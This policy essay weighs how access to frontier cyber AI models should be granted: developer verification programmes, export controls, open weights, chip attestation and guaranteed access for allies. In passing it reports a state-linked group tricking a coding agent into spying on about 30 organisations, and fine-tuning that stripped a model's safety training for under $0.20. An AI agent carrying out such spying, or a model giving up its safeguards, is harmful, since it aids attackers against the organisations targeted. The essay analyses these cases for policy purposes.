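At first, Anthropic itself chose the customers for Mythos Preview, looking for organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

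When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it gave a clearer criterion, which was that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements before they got the model. This is a sensible way to choose the first 200 customers, but it leaves out town hospitals and researchers working alone. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

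In October Anthropic opened a broader scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, to anyone who has a paid account and meets its conditions. The program has three tiers, and Glasswing members move to the highest. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
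|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

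Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

To apply, an administrator signs in to an online portal, gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID and describes the team's work. For Defense Access, the organisation must also declare that it uses multi-factor sign-in and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must additionally declare that it has background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

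Red Team applicants must also prove their experience. A security-testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a recent report or client reference. For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do at the tier below. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

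Approval covers only the organisation's own security work. The Toronto firm that scans hospital software would need a second approval to use Mythos in its product. Anthropic could grant that approval if the hospitals received finished results and couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. If the hospitals could type requests to the model, the firm couldn't apply yet.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

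OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak.

An individual must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They first turn on a stricter form of account security, which disables passwords, and register a physical security key, a small device for signing in. They then verify their identity, and OpenAI decides whether to admit them.

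OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, and an outside company called Persona checks that the business is real. OpenAI then does its own review and names the models, users and projects it has approved. After that, an administrator must switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Staff who use OpenAI's coding tool through ChatGPT must also turn it on before making a request.

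Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so Blue users have to choose between the strongest model and one that refuses less. Daybreak Red organisations don't face that choice, and all of them are eligible for a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval.

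### Logs and revocation

A developer can investigate misuse only if it has records, so Anthropic normally requires customers in its programme to let it retain data. But some customers already have an agreement that Anthropic will store nothing, and eligible ones can keep it when they use Mythos 5.2. If one of them makes a suspicious request, Anthropic can't check the customer's requests from the previous week to see whether it was part of an attack. The company plans to address this with automated monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems. OpenAI treats data storage as a separate agreement, and generally requires projects with no storage to set up a private form of safety processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber.

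Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an API customer exceeds the user limit of its tier, all its projects automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

An individual can lose access to Daybreak by turning off the required account security or removing their only qualifying key. Correcting the mistake doesn't restore access, because the person must verify their identity again and wait for a new review. OpenAI also withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individuals after finding a technical error in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Developers can act quickly to stop an attacker, but they can also cut off honest users before hearing their side.

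### What customer verification can establish

An identity check compares a government document with a live photograph of the applicant. If both are genuine, the developer knows that a real person with that name is applying. A business check shows that a company exists. A physical key makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to take over the account. Accreditations and published work show that the applicant has done this kind of job before.

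These checks do not reveal what the applicant intends to do. A spy with a real passport passes an identity check, and a front company can have a real address and registration number. For some conditions, an organisation only has to declare that it meets them, such as running background checks and having the consent of each system's owner for the test. Its administrator then picks the users. Verification was also of little help with SK Telecom, the South Korean company that officials suspected of links to China, because the dispute was about its connections rather than whether it was a real company.

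Even with a good check, most of the people rejected will be honest, because few applicants are attackers. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use Heron and ten of them are attackers. A check that stops 90% of attackers and wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants will turn away nine attackers and about 200 honest people, and one attacker will still get in. A stricter check might catch that one too, but would probably reject more honest people.

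Verification is still useful after approval. If the tenth attacker misuses Heron, the developer has a name to give the police, and the attacker can't return just by signing up with a new email address. Verification therefore works best together with monitoring, which can reveal a user's intent when checking a passport can't.

Identity checks also put users' privacy at risk. Persona, which checks identities for Anthropic too, holds the documents and photographs on its own systems. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it can view the records, for instance to decide an appeal, but doesn't copy the images or train models on them. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) pointed out that the US government can still demand the data from Persona. Someone abroad who wants to use an American model may have good reason to worry about that.

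### Nationality

To obey the June order without shutting everyone out, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, which these checks weren't designed to establish. Asking everyone for a photo ID would not have been enough, because Anthropic accepts driver's licences, and in most US states these don't show citizenship, as Gizmodo noted. Anthropic would also have needed immigration documents from some foreign users, because the export rules exempt permanent residents.

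Business customers are harder still to check, because verifying the administrator doesn't reveal the nationality of other staff. The developer would have to rely on employers, who usually have better records, to sort their employees by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that both developers and their customers consider whether they need controls of this kind. The model's provider may not even know the names of the people who use a downstream developer's product.

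Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and it took effect on 8 July. HSF Kramer's statement that the company changed the policy after the order, to cover citizenship and nationality, seems to be wrong. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new versions shows a new clause on "Verification Data". Under it, Anthropic may ask users to verify their age or identity, and may then collect an image of their ID, the information on it, a photo or video, and a digital template of their face. The clause doesn't mention citizenship, although an image of a passport would reveal it.

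The change is also too narrow to have solved the problem in June. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it applies only to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the API. Anthropic updated a separate identity-verification policy on 17 June, while the models were offline. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the update was for appeals by a small group of users with flagged accounts and was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". TechCrunch suggested that the closer checks might still help the company handle pressure from the administration. But a developer that checks only a few flagged consumers would still have to shut everyone out again if it received the same order.

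### Objections to developer control

Developers earn money from the access they are supposed to restrict. Axios observed that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI, both then considering going public, keep dangerous capabilities from attackers while still selling them. A company in that position may admit a big customer too easily or release a model too soon. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been almost finished, and government testers had helped to probe them, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met its standard or lowered it.

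The conflict can also affect competitors. A security vendor needs Anthropic's approval to build Mythos into a product, and Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which already runs on Mythos. Anthropic could delay a competitor's application and cite caution as the reason. There is no evidence that it has done this, and Anthropic says it is working with vendors to add Mythos to their products.

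Both companies can answer that they don't allocate places only by price. OpenAI refuses to guarantee paying customers a place in Daybreak, and in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* it offers subsidised use to critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These offers help organisations that couldn't otherwise pay, though they also get more people used to the companies' products. Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful, because a developer whose model helped to shut down a hospital would lose customers, but that reason is weaker when nobody can trace the attack to the model.

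Another objection is that each company sets its own criteria. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for reduced safeguards on Mythos 5.2, its strongest cyber model. The same researcher can get reduced safeguards from OpenAI only on models below GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can apply to both companies and use whichever has the weaker check. Defenders of developer control can reply that an honest applicant rejected by one company can also try the other, and that different models may need different rules. But trying the other company helps little if its model is much worse at the job.

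The hardest objection to answer seems to be that developers owe outsiders nothing. If someone fails OpenAI's verification, its support staff can't overrule the decision or explain which check the person failed. People in regions where Daybreak isn't available can't apply. People whose systems a badly chosen customer might attack have no say in who gets access.

Anthropic's procedure is more generous. The company lists the evidence it wants, lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and gives people who qualify for a lower tier access to it while they wait for a higher one. An applicant can learn far more from this procedure than from the unpublished White House framework. But Anthropic can withdraw these terms by editing a web page, and an applicant has no independent body to appeal to.

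### State standards, applied by developers

A mixed system would keep the developers' speed and give outsiders some protection. Banks already work roughly this way. The law requires them to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and regulators inspect them, but each bank decides who can open an account.

Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning models to access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody independent checks their work. Thresholds set by statute have more authority but are imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that would certify the assignments and publish the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access. Anthropic made a related suggestion in April, writing that an independent body with members from government and business might be the best home for work like Glasswing in the medium term.

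For Heron, the state could set the minimum identity check, how long the developer must keep records, and a deadline for giving applicants a decision with reasons. Heron's developer would still decide on each customer and could suspend one immediately. Independent verifiers of the kind the FRONTIER Act would license could check a sample of its decisions. These measures would reduce the differences between companies and give rejected applicants a reasoned decision to appeal against. The developer would still have a commercial conflict of interest, but favouritism would be easier to detect.

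The government could also share what it knows about particular customers. Banks check applicants against published sanctions lists, and officials could similarly tell developers which organisations they suspect of working for a foreign military. That would catch some front companies that passport checks can't. But officials often can't publish their evidence, so a company such as SK Telecom could lose access without learning why. An independent reviewer with a security clearance would have to examine those cases.

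Anthropic's Specialized Access already combines the two roles, since the company takes applications and reviews them with the government. But it has no deadline and no published standard for the government's part in the review. A law for a mixed system would also have to specify whether a developer may admit a customer when officials object.

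## The case for open availability

Under a mixed system, as under the others, somebody can still refuse a customer. Supporters of open availability think neither officials nor companies should have that power over general-purpose models. Some want developers to publish the weights of their best models, while others would settle for API access that anyone can buy. Publishing the weights protects users better, because a downloaded copy keeps working even if the government orders a recall.

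Capable open-weight models are already on computers all over the world, and no government can recall them. Supporters of openness treat this as an argument against restrictions, though it is usually given as a reason for caution. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that one country is therefore unlikely to contain these models with restrictions, and should work on making them safer to use. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) similarly argues that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

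Open weights also help people who could never train a model themselves. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. A ministry elsewhere can still download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it. Even Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing frontier weights, accept that open models let people keep data private, serve neglected languages and reproduce each other's research. But these benefits are harder to get from frontier models, because a ministry without GPUs couldn't run one even with the weights.

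Wide access also lets more people check a developer's claims. During the June dispute, outsiders could read what Anthropic and the government said about Fable 5, but they couldn't test the model because it was offline. If the weights had been public, any well-equipped laboratory could have measured what the underlying model could do, though not how well Anthropic's classifiers worked.

Supporters of openness also distrust the people who would decide who gets access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the June executive order came soon after the public clash over military use of Claude. That timing raised concerns that the government could use model reviews and export controls to discipline uncooperative companies as well as to protect safety. Developers have a similar power over their customers, some of whom are also their competitors. A licensing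 statute would be meant to limit abuse by requiring reasons for decisions and allowing appeals. Publishing the weights removes the power altogether, so even honest officials can't use it in an emergency.

### Where restricted users go

Gomes mainly argues that restricting access may move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. People who lose access to a model may use unapproved tools, depend on foreign cloud services or switch to suppliers outside Western regulation. Suppose the government limits Heron to American customers, and a bank in Jakarta replaces it with an open model on its own servers. Heron's developer could have noticed if someone at the bank started asking for attack code, but nobody outside the bank can see such requests to the open model.

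The effect depends on what else is available. Gomes expects that a government that restricts some models but subsidises access to a monitored cloud service would keep more users under oversight, although those determined to avoid it would still leave. Gomes favours allowing open weights and building the controls into the chips that run them.

The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025 and found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The company Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

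These figures show that people evade bans and that open models are popular, but none measures what happens when a government restricts a model. The Gartner survey covers employers' bans, and Hugging Face grew while publishing weights was legal. The smuggling complicates Gomes's argument, because it shows that people evade controls on chips too. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain.

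### Five threats and the defences against them

Gomes sorts the dangers of open-weight models into five categories and looks for defences in hardware, software, institutions and liability law. Several hardware defences depend on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of what it is running.

| Threat | Hardware | Software | Institutions and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards by fine-tuning | Signed logs of training runs; limits on unattested computing | Safety tests before release and after changes | Mandatory attack tests; product liability for whoever deploys the altered model |
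| Extracting or distilling a model | Sealed areas of a processor that protect the weights | Watermarks and model fingerprints | Registers of models' origins; liability for unauthorised extraction |
| Covert large-scale use | Attestation that ties a model to a single running copy | API metering and monitoring | Audits; liability for hosting platforms |
| Evading sanctions | Location checks on chips | None listed | Export enforcement; penalties for suppliers and middlemen |
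| Large-scale misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Limits on unattested computing | Output filters and use restrictions | Incident reporting; criminal and civil liability |

Many of the software defences work only when someone hosts the model for users. People who run the weights on their own machines have no metered API or answer filters unless they add them. Limits on computing hardware also look like a weak defence against weapons and cyberattacks. They could stop an operation that needs thousands of chips, but an attacker may need only one server to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

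Gomes replies that fine-tuning is also a weakness of closed models if their customers can do it. In a 2024 experiment, researchers compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's API, for less than $0.20. A policy that restricts only published weights would not prevent this.

Toh and Jain answer that the provider of a closed model can detect such an attack and cut off the attacker. When the weights are public, the developer loses this and every other safeguard it could have applied after release. Tests done before release also lose much of their value. Suppose Heron passes its safety tests in May and its developer publishes the weights. In June, one user removes the model's refusals, another merges the result with a different model, and a third connects it to hacking tools. None of these versions has passed a test, and Heron's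 developer may not know that they exist.

Toh and Jain would keep models for teaching and less capable research models as open as possible. They would offer frontier models only to vetted organisations, on servers that the provider controls. They have the better argument when a model is well ahead of anything already published, because its developer can publish the weights later. Once someone else has published a model that can do the same things, keeping another set of weights private protects very little.

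### Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Supporters of openness often cite history. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) observes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. The best-known example is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

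American intelligence agencies feared that strong encryption would stop them from reading foreign communications. Until 1996 the law treated encryption products as munitions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was difficult for companies that sold through resellers. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere.

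The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, and each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key. In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products more quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack a message encrypted this way in about a month.

Apple, Microsoft and other large companies made versions of their products for foreigners with weaker encryption or none. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weaker one too. Diffie and Landau believe that the government came to value weaker encryption at home at least as much as abroad.

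The export rules were hard to apply to encryption code because it was so easy to copy. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department for permission to export a book on cryptography and a floppy disk with the same text. The department allowed the book but required a licence for the disk. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote an email encryption program called PGP, spent three years under investigation after the program reached foreign users over the internet. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't try to stop it. Diffie and Landau suggest that the PGP book may explain why the grand jury dropped the case.

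Meanwhile, by June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products that were on average about as good as American ones. In 1998, the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years.

The Clinton administration relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list, and in 1998 it lifted the licence requirement for products with 56-bit keys. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys. In September 1999, with a bill to relax the controls on its way to the House floor, the White House announced that it would drop nearly all restrictions on retail products. The new rules came out on 14 January 2000. Companies still had to submit a retail product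 for a single review, but could ship it if they heard nothing within 30 days. Some controls on sales to foreign governments and sanctioned countries remained.

Diffie and Landau judge that export controls succeeded in preventing the widespread use of encryption for forty of the fifty years in which the government relied on them. The controls then gave way because internet users needed encryption, programmers around the world shared source code, and the military itself wanted to buy secure commercial software.

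The weaker products did damage long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could make some browsers use the old export-grade keys, which by then took only hours to crack. Kehl and colleagues report that this flaw, known as FREAK, had exposed connections to hundreds of thousands of websites or more for over a decade.

### How far the comparison holds

Gomes argues that open weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can count centrifuges, and a country that gives one away no longer has it, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and keep the original. Once weights are public, export rules can do little to stop their spread, as was the case with PGP, an encryption program that spread abroad despite US export controls.

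The comparison with encryption is much weaker for a model that stays on its owner's servers. Zimmermann's users had the program and could pass it on, but a Fable customer has only an account and the model's answers. Diffie and Landau write that encryption policy assumed a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, and failed when loose groups of programmers began to write the software together. Anthropic is an identifiable manufacturer and doesn't give customers a copy of the model, so controls on API access may work more like the encryption controls did in their first forty years than in their last ten.

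Frontier models are also much harder to replace than encryption software. One programmer could write PGP, and strong encryption takes little more computing power to run than weak encryption. Only a few companies have the computing power to train a frontier model, so a ban is less likely to lead to suppliers in 70 countries. But one or two good foreign suppliers may be enough to make a ban fail.

Strong encryption mainly protects its users, although it can also hide criminals' messages. A frontier cyber model can help either a hospital or an attacker find the hospital's security flaws, so the success of free encryption doesn't show that releasing such a model would turn out as well.

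### Controlling the chips instead

Because hardware is physical and traceable, Gomes wants governments to regulate the chips and let the weights circulate. The main proposal, called FlexHEG, would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. It could confirm, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model. Gomes suggests three rules to start with:

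- Chips must keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- Models trained with roughly as much computing as current frontier models may run only as attested copies, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips must check in regularly with a licensing authority. A chip that misses its check-in loses some capability but does not shut down.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would review the records and investigate computing that didn't match what the owner had declared. It could order corrections, suspend an owner's certification or refer serious cases to member states, which could cut off access to chips.

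The rule on attested copies would clearly restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes writes that these rules would not. If Heron's developer published its weights, people could download them but could not run them on a new chip without authorisation, and somebody would have to decide who gets it. The proposal would therefore still have a gatekeeper for the top tier, whose control could extend far beyond one company's customers.

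Gomes recognises that governments could use such chips to watch researchers, hurt competitors or switch off computing for political reasons. Several parties would therefore have to approve each enforcement action, independent auditors would check the records, and the rules would expire unless renewed. Even so, foreign buyers might avoid a chip that someone else can turn off remotely.

The technology also isn't ready for frontier models. Most existing systems for sealed, verifiable computing run on ordinary processors, and in one set of tests GPUs were on average 12 times as fast. Chips already in use would keep running for years without the new controls. Gomes compares this to the slow phase-out of leaded petrol, when new products had to meet the standard while old ones wore out. A gradual phase-out may work for future models, but it wouldn't affect weights that people can already run on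 the chips they have. The US chip rule of November 2026 takes the more conventional approach of controlling who buys the chips.

### Whether controls help Chinese suppliers

The commercial argument for openness is that customers who can't rely on American models will buy Chinese ones. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that when American controls are too strict, buyers accept something inferior and other countries develop their own alternatives. He says this has already happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites, encryption and semiconductors.

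Alternatives were easy to find in June 2026. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) noted that the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable open models at almost the same time as the controls. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) interprets the government's retreat as a sign that it could not easily sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Chinese models were also cheap. Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, about a fourteenth of Fable 5's price.

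The way the government acted may have done as much harm as the restriction itself. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile, and CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, considers the resulting doubts about American suppliers justified. The order also undercut the administration's own trade policy. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the administration had been promoting exports of the whole American AI "stack" of chips, models and software that work together. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), possible regulation could now give companies another reason to use several AI suppliers, which might limit the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI.

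It is hard to say how many customers will switch to Chinese models because of the controls, which lasted less than three weeks. The price difference gave customers a reason to switch anyway. Stable, published rules could also address the complaint about volatility, and a licensing system could provide them without opening access to everyone.

Unrestricted sales can also help Chinese developers. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that American chips have helped these developers catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reinsch expects heavily exported technology to reach China and Russia by some route. He thinks that both too much control and too little fail, and that the United States would do better to innovate faster.

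Chinese models may not stay available abroad either. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on them. If Beijing imposed such controls, a customer who had switched from Fable to a Chinese API could lose access a second time. A customer who had downloaded the weights would keep the current model but might not get later versions.

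## The case for guaranteed access for allied countries

A country without a leading AI developer can lose access to American models if Washington orders it, and may lose access to future Chinese models if Beijing does. Governments in this position don't necessarily oppose controls. French President Emmanuel Macron has said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. But these governments resent having no say when another state cuts off a model their hospitals and banks use. They want supplier governments to guarantee access by agreement, and they want domestic substitutes where they can't get a guarantee they trust.

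### What allies said and what they have obtained

The June order came on a Friday, three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", and the British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

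At the summit, Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He urged the United States to share its best models and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they abruptly cut off access. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

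*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cited diplomats who said that G7 representatives had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The White House replied that it had "an open line of communication" with its allies. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the meeting had settled nothing.

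The government favoured Americans when it restored access to the models. Organisations in more than 15 countries had used Mythos before the order, but the first to get Mythos 5 back were all in the United States. Another IAPP article reasonably argues that the shutdown itself was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because Americans lost the models too and export control was probably the only legal tool available.

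The European Union has since obtained some access by negotiating with the companies. In June Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides still had to agree on security terms. ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months later, but not the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

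Governments have also made agreements with each other. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about frontier AI and coordinate their tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). On 9 November six governments, including those of France, Canada and the Netherlands, signed a declaration in Paris that calls for advanced AI to be "widely available to all". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, and they promise to comply with safety standards under national authorities. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked effective means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The United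 States was not among the first signatories, so the declaration doesn't restrain the government that issued the June order.

### Access as part of national cyber defence

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two researchers at the University of Surrey, makes the fullest argument for guaranteed access. It starts with an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Defenders can use the same capabilities. In July 2025 a Google agent found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used SQLite database, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

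If a supplier obeys a government order to cut off an allied country, a hospital there loses the model, while an attacker may still have a stolen account, a front company or an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country can end up facing near-frontier attacks without frontier tools to defend itself.

This matters less than it might seem, because the attacks they review mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can fix without a frontier model. They accept that a poorer country would almost certainly gain more today by fixing those weaknesses than by training a model. But their case for access has become stronger since they wrote in August. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find unknown flaws even in many well-protected systems, so good basic security may no longer be enough.

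### Why most countries can't train their own

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. They expect the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At the slower rate, a country that paid for a $1 billion run in 2027 would need $5.8 billion for an equivalent run two years later. It would also need a cluster of around 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and researchers whom the leading companies already pay very well.

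Britain has strong AI research and plans to spend £2 billion on public computing. Yet its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually American. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies may still depend on American chips.

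Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than $10 million in 2026. A determined government can therefore match last year's models, which would be enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing ordinary code, but perhaps not for finding the flaws that an attacker can find with this year's.

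### What a guarantee would contain

Because training is expensive, Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate for access as they do for energy supplies. A guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement.

Suppose Canada negotiated such an agreement for Heron. The United States would publish a list of the dangers that justify a cut-off and give Canada 72 hours' notice before one, so that officials from both countries could examine the evidence. Hospitals and power companies on an agreed list would keep access to Heron during a cut-off. Other Canadian customers, including the Toronto firm, could use the previous version for 90 days. If the United States broke these terms, Canada could claim compensation or buy reserved capacity on another American model.

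The United States would be most tempted to break the agreement in an emergency. In June officials wanted Fable offline within hours, so 72 hours of consultation would have seemed far too slow. An agreement could allow immediate suspension and require consultation afterwards, but then it wouldn't protect the hospitals on the first night.

A government may also want to use access as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Nolan notes that the Trump administration had already imposed unexpected tariffs on allies and demanded Greenland from Denmark. Countries may have to make political concessions to keep their access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a close AI partnership.

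A promise of access may not outlast the government that made it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. A ratified treaty would be harder to abandon but would take much longer to negotiate.

A company's promise is weaker still, because the company has to obey its own government. RUSI notes that Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. But customers would probably lose service during the case unless a judge blocked the order at once.

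Allies have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print advanced chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using such strengths in negotiations. But carrying out a threat to withhold the machines would hurt ASML and reduce the supply of chips that Europe itself needs.

### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation shows how allies have responded to this kind of dependence before. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver could be off by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice, but the United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. European governments decided they needed their own system and in 2002 agreed to fund developing Galileo.

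The Pentagon objected, partly because Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new American military signal, which would have made Galileo hard to jam in a war. In 2004 the two sides agreed on signals that avoided this problem. Three years later, the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. Removing the capability was more convincing than promising not to use it, because a future president couldn't restore it just by changing the policy. The United States could still jam GPS locally.

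Galileo began offering services in December 2016. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, most users could rely on GPS because their receivers used both systems. Russia and China also have their own systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the alternatives to GPS at tens of billions of dollars. They see Galileo as a warning that even allies will pay for duplicates if one state controls something they all need.

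The comparison with Galileo supports their diagnosis better than it supports building a European frontier model. Europe could take 14 years to build Galileo because a navigation satellite stays useful for more than a decade, even with an old design. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced its most capable cyber model three times between April and November 2026, so a model that took even two years longer to build than its competitors would no longer be at the frontier.

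A copy of the weights in an allied data centre would be the nearest AI equivalent to satellites without the degrading feature. If Canada held Heron's weights and ran the model itself, the United States could withhold the next version but couldn't switch off the current one.

### Running models at home

Few developers of closed models are likely to hand over the weights of their best models, so most countries would have to run open-weight models or less advanced licensed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate the cost of the kinds of control that a country without a frontier developer can afford.

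| What the country controls | Rough cost | Help in a sudden cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Its own servers, running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, if it already holds a good enough model |
| Data kept under national law, with power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work | Little, though it keeps sensitive data from foreign governments |
| Models adapted to local languages and needs | Less than $10 million each | Yes, for work that doesn't need a frontier model |
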